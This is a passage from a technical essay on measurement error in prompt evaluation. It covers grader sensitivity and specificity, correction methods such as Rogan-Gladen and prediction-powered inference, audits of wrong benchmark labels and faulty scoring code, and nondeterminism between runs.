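A weighted objective depends on that distance. Suppose A's extra cost is worth 3.5 points of accuracy to the user. A then wins by half a point on true accuracy, but B wins by half a point on measured accuracy, even though the grader has ranked the two prompts' accuracy correctly. The measured scores lead to the wrong choice whenever the extra cost is worth between 3 and 4 points.

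Maximising J × accuracy − λ × cost selects the same prompt as maximising accuracy − (λ/J) × cost, so with a J of 0.75 the search weights cost a third more heavily than the user intended. A user who knows J can correct this by multiplying λ by J. Marking errors can also distort a minimum standard. A rule that selects the cheapest prompt scoring at least 88% would reject A, which scores 87.5% although its true accuracy meets the standard.

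Marking errors also make the gap between two prompts harder to detect. Suppose only prompt A is right on 8% of items and only prompt B on 4%. With perfect marks, a paired comparison needs about 580 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the grader errs independently on the two answers to an item, the comparison needs about 1,640 items, because the measured gap is smaller and more pairs of marks disagree. It would need fewer than 1,640 with a grader that gives identical answers the same mark.

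### When the error rates depend on the prompt

If B's mistakes are harder to spot and the grader's specificity on B's answers is 0.50, the grader passes 70 of B's 140 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 28.

| | True accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 87.5% |
| B, same error rates as A | 86% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 84.5% |
| B, more false passes | 86% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 88.7% |
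| B, fewer false fails | 86% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 87.9% |

At 88.7%, B appears to be both cheaper and more accurate than A, so A drops off the Pareto front. A user who looks only at the front would not see A. The order reverses once the specificity for B falls below about 0.59.

The last row reverses the order with a much smaller change. One point of specificity moves B's score by only 0.14 points, because 14% of its answers are wrong, while one point of sensitivity moves it by 0.86. When prompts are already accurate, small differences in how often the grader rejects right answers therefore matter more than equal differences in how often it passes wrong ones. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about changes to products built on language models. If a grader is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, a true gain of 2 points can appear as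 an expected loss of 0.25 points. Testing on more items makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

Lee and colleagues name response length, style and prompt type as factors that might affect a grader's error rates. There are several ways in which a change of prompt could do so:

- **Explanations.** B might be a one-line instruction after which the task model adds a sentence of justification, while A spends more on worked examples and gets back a bare label. A plausible reason for the wrong label could persuade a grader that doesn't see the reference label.
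- **Hedging.** A longer answer has room for "mostly positive, though some would call it mixed". A lenient grader might pass that for either label.
- **Format.** Exact match has this problem too. If 5% of A's right answers end in a full stop that the code doesn't remove, A scores 85.5%. B, with clean output, scores 86%.
- **The kind of mistake.** Specificity is an average over wrong answers. If A's examples eliminate the obvious mistakes, the ones that remain are harder to spot, and the grader's specificity on A's answers falls although the grader itself hasn't changed.

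Differences of this size occur between task models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one grader had a sensitivity of 0.75 on one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.99 on another's. Changing the prompt on a single task model may well affect the grader's sensitivity less, but a difference of about 3.5 points is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

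A high rate of agreement with human marks doesn't rule this out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader that agrees with the truth on a share r of answers can still overstate or understate accuracy by up to 1 − r. If nothing else is known about the grader, the right order of two prompts is guaranteed only when their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). The grader in the example agrees with the truth on about 93% of answers, so the order is guaranteed only for gaps of more than about 14 points. Guaranteeing it for a 4-point gap would take more than 98% agreement for each prompt. These are worst cases, and a real grader will usually do better, but the agreement rate alone can't show that it does.

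### Wrong reference labels

A wrong reference label also causes marking errors. Suppose that there are two classes, that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that the wrong ones are unrelated to the items the task model finds difficult. A right answer then fails 5% of the time, and a wrong answer passes 5% of the time because it happens to match the wrong label. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, J is 0.90, and

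measured accuracy = 0.90 × true accuracy + 0.05.

A scores 86.0% and B scores 82.4%, so the gap is 3.6 points and the ranking is correct. With more classes, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. If there are four classes and the wrong labels are spread evenly over them, specificity rises to about 0.98, but a perfect prompt still can't score above 95%.

The calculation depends on the two kinds of error being unrelated. Often they won't be, because an ambiguous or sarcastic review can mislead an annotator and a model in the same way. Here is an invented case with two classes and 1,000 items, in which B makes every mistake that the labels contain and A makes none of them:

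| | Items | A right | B right | A marked correct | B marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 950 | 850 | 860 | 850 | 860 |
| Label wrong | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 860 | 850 | 910 |

A is 4 points better but scores 6 points worse, although 95% of the labels are correct. The reason is that on a mislabelled item, fixing an error counts as a break. With two classes,

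measured gap = net fixes on correctly labelled items − net fixes on mislabelled items,

both as shares of all items. The true gap is the sum of the two terms. If label errors are unrelated to the prompts' errors, the second term is 5% of the true gap, and the formula reduces to the 0.90 above. If A's improvements are concentrated on the mislabelled items, the measured gap can be zero or negative.

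Mistakes that one prompt shares with the labels distort a comparison when the other prompt gets those items right. They don't change the gap when both prompts make them, and two prompts on the same task model probably share many mistakes. If A and B had both made all 50 of the labels' mistakes, both scores would have been 5 points too high and the gap would still have been 4 points.

This is most likely when a language model has written the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme case for tasks with two classes. If a set of classifiers are all right wherever the labelling model is right, and differ only in how many of its mistakes they avoid, scoring them against its labels completely reverses their order. This is because a classifier loses a point for each mistake it avoids. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B, 79% of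 them right, as labels for a multiple-choice exam, the order of ten leading models changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

A grader without the reference label can have the same problem. If it repeats the task model's classification of each review, mistakes included, it will pass every answer. Its specificity is then zero and every prompt scores 100%. Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of another model's 84 confident errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a way to correct for errors by combining several imperfect measurements instead of collecting human labels. The method's main limitation is the assumption that the measurements err independently once the true label and known features of the item,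 such as its difficulty, are taken into account.

### Correcting the score of prompt A

A tester with a calibration set can reverse the effect of the grader's errors. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to graders:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / J.

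For A this gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 0.90, and for B it gives 0.86. The gap is again 4 points, and the weighted objective selects A.

In practice the tester has to estimate all three inputs, and the errors in the estimates add up. Write m for the measured accuracy on n test answers, and let the calibration set contain R right answers and W wrong ones. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately

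[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/W + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/R] / J².

The three terms in the brackets come from the sample of test answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 of A's answers, and people and the grader both mark 200 others, of which 180 are right and 20 wrong. Correcting the score then removes a bias of 2.5 points but raises the standard error from 1.0 to 2.7 points.

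Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs, by a factor of 1.33 when J is 0.75 and by a factor of 5 when J is 0.20. The estimate of J is also uncertain. With only 20 wrong answers in the calibration set, the specificity estimate has a standard error of 9 points.

The tester could also ignore the grader and use only the 200 human marks, which would give a standard error of 2.1 points. This is smaller than the corrected score's standard error, and would be even if the grader marked an unlimited number of answers. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worthwhile. If the number of graded answers is unlimited and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for a prompt with 50% accuracy, and above about 93% for a prompt with 90% accuracy.

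### Giving the grader's marks less weight

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data, but it takes the grader's pass rate on the test answers and adds the average difference between human and grader marks on the calibration set. On A's calibration set, people pass 180 of the 200 answers and the grader passes 175 (171 correctly and 4 wrongly), so PPI adds 2.5 percentage points to the grader's pass rate.

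PPI, the Rogan-Gladen correction and the human marks alone are all versions of one formula:

corrected accuracy = human score on the calibration set + weight × (pass rate on the test answers − pass rate on the calibration set).

The human score is unbiased, but the 200 calibration answers may happen to be better or worse than the rest. A difference between the grader's two pass rates is evidence of that, and the weight determines how strongly the estimate responds to it. PPI uses a weight of 1. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1/J gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. With a weight of 0, the estimate is just the human score.

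*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. For A, an answer has a 98% chance of being right if the grader passes it and a 36% chance if the grader fails it, a difference of about 0.62. The best weight is a little lower, 0.62 × 1,000/1,200 ≈ 0.51, because the calibration set's pass rate is also a noisy estimate.

The table shows what each method gives if 86.5% of the test answers pass, one point less than on the calibration set.

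| Method | Weight | Estimate for A | Standard error | What has to be the same for calibration and test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 0 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | Share of right answers |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 89.5% | 1.7 points | Joint distribution of human and grader marks |
| PPI | 1 | 89.0% | 2.1 points | Average difference between human and grader marks |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 | 88.7% | 2.7 points | Sensitivity and specificity |

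Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds beyond the example. In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance any of these methods can achieve, and Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than PPI for any imperfect grader with a J above zero. As J approaches zero, the PPI++ weight also approaches zero, so the estimate approaches the one from the human marks alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen weight grows without limit. The proof assumes that the calibration answers are a random subset of the answers under test.

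### Which prompt's answers to calibrate on

That assumption fails if a tester calibrates on one prompt's answers and corrects another's score. Suppose the 200 calibration answers come from B, and the grader has the same error rates for both prompts. Human and grader marks differ by only 1.5 points on B's answers, so PPI gives A a score of 89.0%. PPI++, with the best weight for B's answers, gives 87.7%, because it heavily weights the human score of 86% on answers that didn't come from A. Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 90%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers are right, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer this method despite its larger variance. For the same reason, testers can add extra wrong answers to the calibration set to estimate specificity better.

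Rogan-Gladen fails if the error rates themselves differ. Take the case in which the specificity for B is 0.50 and B scores 88.7%. With A's error rates, the corrected accuracy for B is (0.887 − 0.20)/0.75 = 91.6%. The uncorrected score was 2.7 points too high, and the corrected one is 5.6 points too high. Fiedler gives the general formula for this error:

(θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J,

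where the differences are the prompt's own rates minus the borrowed ones, and J comes from the borrowed rates. For B it is 0.14 × 0.30/0.75 = 0.056.

A correction with shared error rates can't fix a wrong ranking either. It divides the measured gap by J, so B's false lead grows from 1.2 points to 1.6. When the ranking is right, the correction restores the size of the gap but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it, because the standard error grows by at least the same factor.

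Calibrating on each prompt's own answers fixes this. For B, both methods then return 86% on average, but PPI++ is more precise. With 200 calibration answers and 1,000 test answers, its standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 4.9 points for Rogan-Gladen, which is less precise because J is only 0.45. If the error rates also vary within a prompt's answers, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and also has a version for groups.

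According to Fiedler, separate calibration doubles the labelling cost of comparing two models. It can be much cheaper in classification, because a person who labels a review has in effect marked every possible answer to it. The same 200 labelled reviews can therefore calibrate the grader for A, B and any later prompt, and the tester only has to run each prompt and the grader on those reviews. New human marks are necessary if the explanation counts as part of the answer, or if a program can't reduce the answer to a label.

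### How many human labels a grader can save

For prompt A, PPI++ with 200 human marks and 1,000 graded answers is as precise as 326 human marks alone, so the grader makes each human mark worth 1.63. More graded answers would raise this figure, but only up to a limit. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true marks. They also prove that no other unbiased method can exceed it if it uses only the marks and no further information about the items. For A the limit is 1.86. For B with the lower specificity it is 1.32.

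Their main result is that if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the task model is right, ρ² is at most one half, and the grader can at best double the value of the human labels. For example, suppose the task model and the grader are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers. Even if the grader catches all 100 wrong answers, its own 100 errors must then be right answers that it fails. Half of its 200 fails are therefore false, and it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1.8.

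High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of human labels needed. A grader that fails 10% of A's answers at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time, and its 90% pass rate would match A's true accuracy. But its marks would contain no information about which answers are right, so the tester would need as many human labels as without the grader.

The bound is looser if the grader makes fewer errors than the task model, and can be as high as 4 if it makes half as many. This could apply to prompt searches, which commonly pair a cheap task model with a strong grader. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on the multiple-choice exam, though, yes-or-no marks gave savings above a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead improved the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two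 when the evaluated model was stronger than the grader. A grader that sees the reference label may make far fewer errors, but it needs a label for every item and so saves no labelling.

The saving also shrinks as the prompts improve. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the limit is about 2.5 for a prompt with 60% accuracy, 1.9 at 90% and 1.3 at 97%. A grader is therefore most useful early in a search, when prompts are weak and the differences between them are large. It replaces very few human labels towards the end, when the remaining prompts are a point or two apart.

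## Audits of reference labels and scoring code

The calculations above assumed that 5% of the reference labels were wrong. Measured rates range from under 1% to more than 20%, depending on the dataset and what counts as wrong. Faults in the code that reads the answers can distort measured accuracy far more than wrong labels do, and their effect is more likely to depend on how a prompt is worded.

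### How auditors find wrong labels

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so most auditors use models to flag suspect items and check only those. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) did this for ten datasets, including the English IMDb film reviews. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) covered four datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed samples of fifteen older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks.

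| Audit | An item is suspect if | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, IMDb | a trained classifier contradicts the label | five crowd workers | 2.9% of 25,000 labels rejected |
| Nahum and colleagues | the combined answer of four language models contradicts the label | two of the researchers | 6% to 21% of labels wrong, in samples of 160 |
| Vendrow and colleagues | at least one leading model contradicts the label | the researchers | 11% of 3,062 text questions faulty |
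| Land and Bikel | stronger models match the label less often than weaker ones | mainly GPT-5.4 | 81% of 874 flagged items wrong or subjective |
| Berriche and colleagues | most models contradict the label | an automated checker with web search | 24% of 998 flagged items wrong |

The last two results are shares of the flagged items, so they measure how well the flagging works, not how many labels in the dataset are wrong. Land and Bikel's figure may also be too high, because strong models flag an item when they reject its label, and a strong model then judges whether they were right.

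The first three results are closer to minimum rates, since nobody checked the items the models didn't flag. Northcutt and colleagues measured the effect of this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Experts found a label problem in 16% of the unflagged images they reviewed, which raised the estimated rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

Translation can add errors that none of these audits would catch. A translated dataset, such as the Portuguese IMDb reviews in the MOPrompt experiment, normally keeps its original labels. If a reviewer calls a film "wicked" as praise and the translation uses a word for "evil", the positive label is wrong for the text that the task model reads. A translation can also lose sarcasm or drop a negation. Northcutt and colleagues checked the English reviews, so their 2.9% includes no errors of this kind. To find them, someone has to read the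 translated text without seeing the label.

### Wrong labels and contested items

Of the 725 IMDb labels that the crowd workers rejected, 173 had a majority for the opposite label, and the other 552 had no majority for any answer. So about 0.7% of the labels are clearly wrong and another 2.2% are contested. A sample of 100 reviews would contain about three doubtful labels, which equals the number of reviews misclassified by the prompts that scored 97% in the MOPrompt experiment.

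Clear mistakes are also a minority of the flawed questions in the older benchmarks. Excluding the one image benchmark, Vendrow and colleagues found 26 questions with a wrong answer that they could correct, and removed another 310 that were ambiguous, contradicted themselves or lacked information.

Experts don't always agree on which kind they are looking at. In Nahum and colleagues' audit, two experts agreed on 76% of the suspect items before discussing them and on 93% afterwards. When models judge the labels, the number of errors found depends on how many models must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had marked the better of two answers. One model found 191 wrong labels, but at least two of three models confirmed only 118 of them, and all three confirmed 38. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which relabelled two logic datasets, notes that there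 are no standard criteria for calling an item ambiguous.

A third possibility is that the labelling rules are unclear. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, looked at the classes that language models confused most often in two social-science datasets and found gaps and contradictions in the written rules. Rewriting those rules reduced errors on held-out texts, though some rewrites helped only one of the two models tested.

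On contested items, a prompt search can raise measured accuracy by finding a prompt that describes the annotators' habits, such as counting a lukewarm review as negative. This is an improvement only for users who want to reproduce those habits.

Some labelling inconsistencies can be found without human judgement. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a classifier can tell if a record of actions breaks a policy. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, searched it for identical inputs with different labels and found 143 such examples among the 11,545 in one test set. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of them wrong, so no prompt can raise its accuracy on that test set above 99.5%. The search doesn't show which of the conflicting labels are right.

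### What corrected labels do to scores and rankings

In Nahum and colleagues' audit, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with corrected labels. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model they had fine-tuned on uncorrected labels from the same datasets, dropped from 76% to 73% and from second to eighth place among nine models. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the relabelling method. The experts relabelled only items where the language models' combined answer contradicted the label, so a correction could change that answer's score from wrong to right but never from right to wrong. Wrong labels that matched the combined answer stayed in the test. Any audit that checks only the items models get wrong has the same problem to a lesser degree.

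Northcutt and colleagues found that rankings changed much less, with the order of 34 image classifiers staying largely the same after the ImageNet labels were corrected. On the mislabelled images alone, the order nearly reversed, and the classifier ranked first on the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones. Some of that reversal is inevitable, because a classifier that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one.

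Label problems make up more of the remaining errors as models improve. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to faulty questions or answers. The share was 48% on GSM8K, which is harder, but only 10% on Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, so high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the remaining errors come from faulty questions or answers.

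A systematic label error can also favour one model. The program that computed the reference answers for 300 tax cases in RuleArena did not apply an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. When Xiao and Cai fixed this one step, 27 reference answers changed, and Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 correct answers to 4.

### From free text to a label

When a task model answers in free text, the parser usually searches for a pattern, such as the text after "Final answer:", and applies a fallback rule if nothing matches.

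Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured what this costs for 36 open-weight models. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern matching with the marks of a model grader that saw the reference answers. People agreed with that grader on 97.5% of a sample of more than 3,000 marks. These are some of the results for multiple-choice questions, in percentage points:

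| Task model | Change in accuracy under pattern matching | From answers not found | From answers found but not matched correctly | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −7.0 | −0.6 | −6.3 | up 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 18 |

Nearly all of the loss occurs after the program has found an answer, so a low rate of parsing failures is poor evidence that the scoring works.

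Human grading has also revealed errors in automatic scoring. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that people who read the answers to a set of arithmetic problems marked 95.2% of Claude 3 Opus's answers and 95.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's correct. The automatic extractor, which took the last number in each answer, gave them scores of 82.5% and 89.8%, a gap of about seven points.

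The largest correction in Xiao and Cai's audit was to the scoring code for a tax task, which deleted decimal points and so converted "$259,487.13" to 25,948,713. They fixed this, along with a rule that rejected every answer of zero, and rescored the same responses. The number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the model that had ranked first of three came last.

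Evaluation code sometimes prevents a model from answering. One benchmark audited by Berriche and colleagues stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons first, so the code cut it off before it answered. Removing this limit raised its score by 85.9 points. On another benchmark, the code set a limit of five output tokens, but the provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the parser found answer letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

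A parser can misread a refusal in the same way. If a model writes "I can't judge whether this review is positive or negative", a program that takes the first label it finds will record "positive".

That leaves the fallback rule, for which there are three common choices:

- **Count the item as wrong.** Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that their own program could read only 44% of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and had marked the other 56% wrong. When they changed the format of the questions, the score moved partly because the share of readable answers moved.
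- **Leave the item out.** Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions in a test that Berriche and colleagues examined. Both were right, so its official score was 100%. Counting all the questions gives 0.2%.
- **Assign a default label.** If the default is "negative" and half the reviews are negative, half of the unreadable answers count as correct. If 90% are negative, so do 90% of the unreadable answers.

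Excluding items is hard to defend even when few are affected. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a parser that extracted 98.7% of 500 answers checked by hand. The remaining responses contained contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper excludes these responses from the accuracy because it considers them genuine model failures, but that is a reason to count them as wrong.

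Berriche and colleagues scored the same outputs on one benchmark by several matching rules. One model got 0.3% if the whole output had to match and 80.0% if only the beginning did. Gaps that large are not typical, and the median among the affected models was 1.3 points. A language model can also extract the answers from the outputs. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo extracted the same answer as human readers 97.7% of the time.

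A parsing failure is a measurement error if the finished product will use a more tolerant parser than the test does, because the test then understates the prompt's accuracy. If the product will use the same parser, an unreadable answer will also be a failure for its users, and the low score is correct.

### The wording of labels and the output format

Small details of a prompt can determine whether a model gives a valid answer. The prompt in one cybersecurity benchmark included a literal placeholder in its example of the answer format. Of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested, two returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers after the placeholder was removed.

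On another benchmark, three styles of prompt were compared using the same items and parser: a plain instruction, an instruction with examples, and a request to reason first. Scores for a single model differed by up to 40 points, with a median difference of 7. Some of this will be a real change in accuracy, because each style produces new answers. But the parser reads only the last line, so a model that names the right techniques in its reasoning and leaves one out at the end gets no credit for that technique.

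How a prompt lists the labels can matter too. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (Choudhari, McIlwraith et al., 2025) compared four prompt optimisers on about 2,500 travel products sold by Viator, an online marketplace. The task was to give each product one label, such as "Canal Cruise" or "Food Tours", from a list of 12 to 23 for its destination. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o mini was the task model, which the paper calls the scorer.

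Choudhari and colleagues marked the labels listed in the starting prompt with hyphens, numbers or letters, kept the order the same, and told the model to ignore a label's position. The results of APE, an optimiser that mostly rewords the starting prompt, changed noticeably with numbers and letters, while those of the other three optimisers were largely unaffected. They suggest that this is because the other optimisers add a definition of each label, whereas APE's prompts contain only the names. If they are right, definitions make a prompt less sensitive to formatting but also more expensive. Prompts from OPRO, which adds definitions, averaged about 1,300 tokens, compared with about 185 for a product description.

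The paper's cost figures include the search for a prompt but not the use of the finished prompt. OPRO's searches cost 18% more on average than those of APE-OPRO, a hybrid that starts from short prompts and reaches similar accuracy. ProTeGi, which revises prompts based on the errors they produce, had the best overall results and cost less than either.

Two experts independently labelled every product, agreed on 87.3% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. If each expert's label was chosen in half of those cases, each expert's first labels would match the final ones about 94% of the time. A prompt that reached 94% would then be doing as well as an expert, and any further gain might come from matching how the two settled their disagreements.

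### The same prompt run twice

The same prompt and item can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the last digit. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if added from the left, but to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Servers process several requests together, and fast software changes the order of addition with the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, other people's requests can therefore change which one the model picks.

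Variation between runs affects borderline items most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability varied significantly between runs when it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A mixed review is therefore more likely than a clearly negative one to get different labels on different runs.

Estimates of how much accuracy varies between reruns differ widely. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five models five times each at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.8 points. At 0.8 points, the difference in accuracy between two prompts, each run once, would still have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points from reruns alone. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) repeated runs on eight multiple-choice tasks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites double-digit swings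 in accuracy from that work. Answer length may explain some of the gap, because a chain of reasoning has hundreds of places where a near-tie can occur, compared with one or two in a bare label, and one changed word can change everything after it.

But different text doesn't always mean a different label. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's repeated runs at temperature zero produced distinct text, but that figure includes harmless changes in wording.

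The amount of variation also depends on the prompt. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) asked models five times whether each pair of code samples did the same thing. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the rate of consistent answers differed by more than 0.4 between prompts, while for most models the temperature had little effect. Some models can't be run at a temperature of zero. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic marking, required a temperature of at least 1.

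Repeating a whole prompt search adds another source of variation, because each search can end with a different prompt. In Choudhari and colleagues' experiment, weighted F1 scores had standard deviations of 2 to 4 points over five repeats, depending on the optimiser. Weighted F1 combines missed items and false alarms for each label and gives common labels more weight. The researchers ran only one search per setting when they tested whether more iterations help. Some scores fell as iterations rose from 5 to 15, but a fall of a few points could be chance.

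### Errors that favour one prompt

Most of these audits compare models. Wrong labels should usually distort a comparison of two prompts less than a comparison of two models, because the same task model makes many of the same mistakes with both prompts. Parsing errors can distort a prompt comparison just as much as a model comparison, because the prompt determines the form of the answer.

| Source of error | Which prompt gains |
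|---|---|
| Wrong label, both prompts give the same answer | neither |
| Contested label | the one that describes the annotators' habits |
| Strict matching | the one that specifies the output format |
| Limit on output length | the one with shorter answers |
| Unreadable answers left out | the one that fails mainly on hard items |
| Run-to-run variation | either, by chance |

A limit on output length also biases the trade-off between cost and accuracy. It lowers the measured accuracy of prompts that ask for reasoning, which usually cost more, so the cheaper prompt looks closer in accuracy to the more expensive one than it is.

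A tester who only wants to compare two prompts can check far fewer labels than these audits did, because only the items on which the prompts' answers differ can affect the gap between their scores. If two prompts disagree on ten of 100 reviews, the tester needs to reread only those ten, ideally without knowing which prompt gave which answer. Parsing needs a separate check because a faulty parser can turn two different answers into the same label. Reading a random sample of each prompt's raw outputs would reveal the common faults, and in most tests there are few enough answers the parser can't read that the tester can read them all.

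## Tests of graders against human labels

A grader that replaces a parser removes the parser's marking errors but adds its own. To measure the grader's errors, the tester has people mark the same answers and counts how often the grader agrees with them.

Human annotators need grading rules too. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told its annotators to mark as a teacher would. If the reference answer is "December 20", then "December" fails, but "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the addition is not wrong. A grader without these rules may pass "December" because it applies a different standard, and this will count as an error in the comparison.

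### What an agreement rate leaves out

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people and a grader marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader fails | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and the human labelers agreed on 88.3% of the answers. People accepted 72% of the answers and the grader accepted 62%, so an accuracy figure from this grader would be ten percentage points too low. The grader accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of those that people rejected (its specificity). It tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the official one.

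Agreement gets less informative as prompts improve. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and compare it with a useless one that passes everything:

| True accuracy of the answers | Agreement, useless grader | Agreement, real grader | Cohen's kappa, real grader | Balanced accuracy, real grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 89.0% | 0.77 | 0.875 |
| 90% | 90% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.875 |
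| 97% | 97% | 94.6% | 0.44 | 0.875 |

In the last row, the grader that passes everything agrees with people more often than the one that catches four mistakes out of five. Cohen's kappa, which many of these studies report, rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The grader that passes everything always has a kappa of 0, but the other grader's kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.44 across the table even though that grader hasn't changed.

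Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders exactly as J does. Collot and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy, simulated 100,000 choices among three graders, each time checking which grader best ranked five models. The grader with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, and the grader with the highest agreement did so in 67.5%. The simulation drew the graders' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes half of them worse than guessing, so the percentages are weak evidence about the graders that people choose between in practice.

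J also has a limitation, because it reflects only how much of a true gap survives in the scores, not the noise that false flags add. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Grader A catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, while grader B catches 40 and flags nothing wrongly. A has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20, and Collot and colleagues call it the better grader. But B would need about a quarter fewer responses to detect the same small difference between two sets of responses that both break the rule about 20% of the time. Balanced accuracy is still the better single figure to apply from one prompt's answers to another's, provided that the error rates stay the same.

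Many checks are also too small to estimate specificity precisely. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled grader decisions, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. If 45 of the 50 graded answers were right, only five would test whether the grader can spot a mistake.

### How far people agree with each other

Three Thai examiners gave one essay in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) scores of 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 to 6. The examiner who gave a 1 did so because the answer left out the decisive section of the law, and the examiner who gave a 7 accepted the reasoning without it. The models' measured accuracy on this essay therefore depends on which examiner's score is used as the human label.

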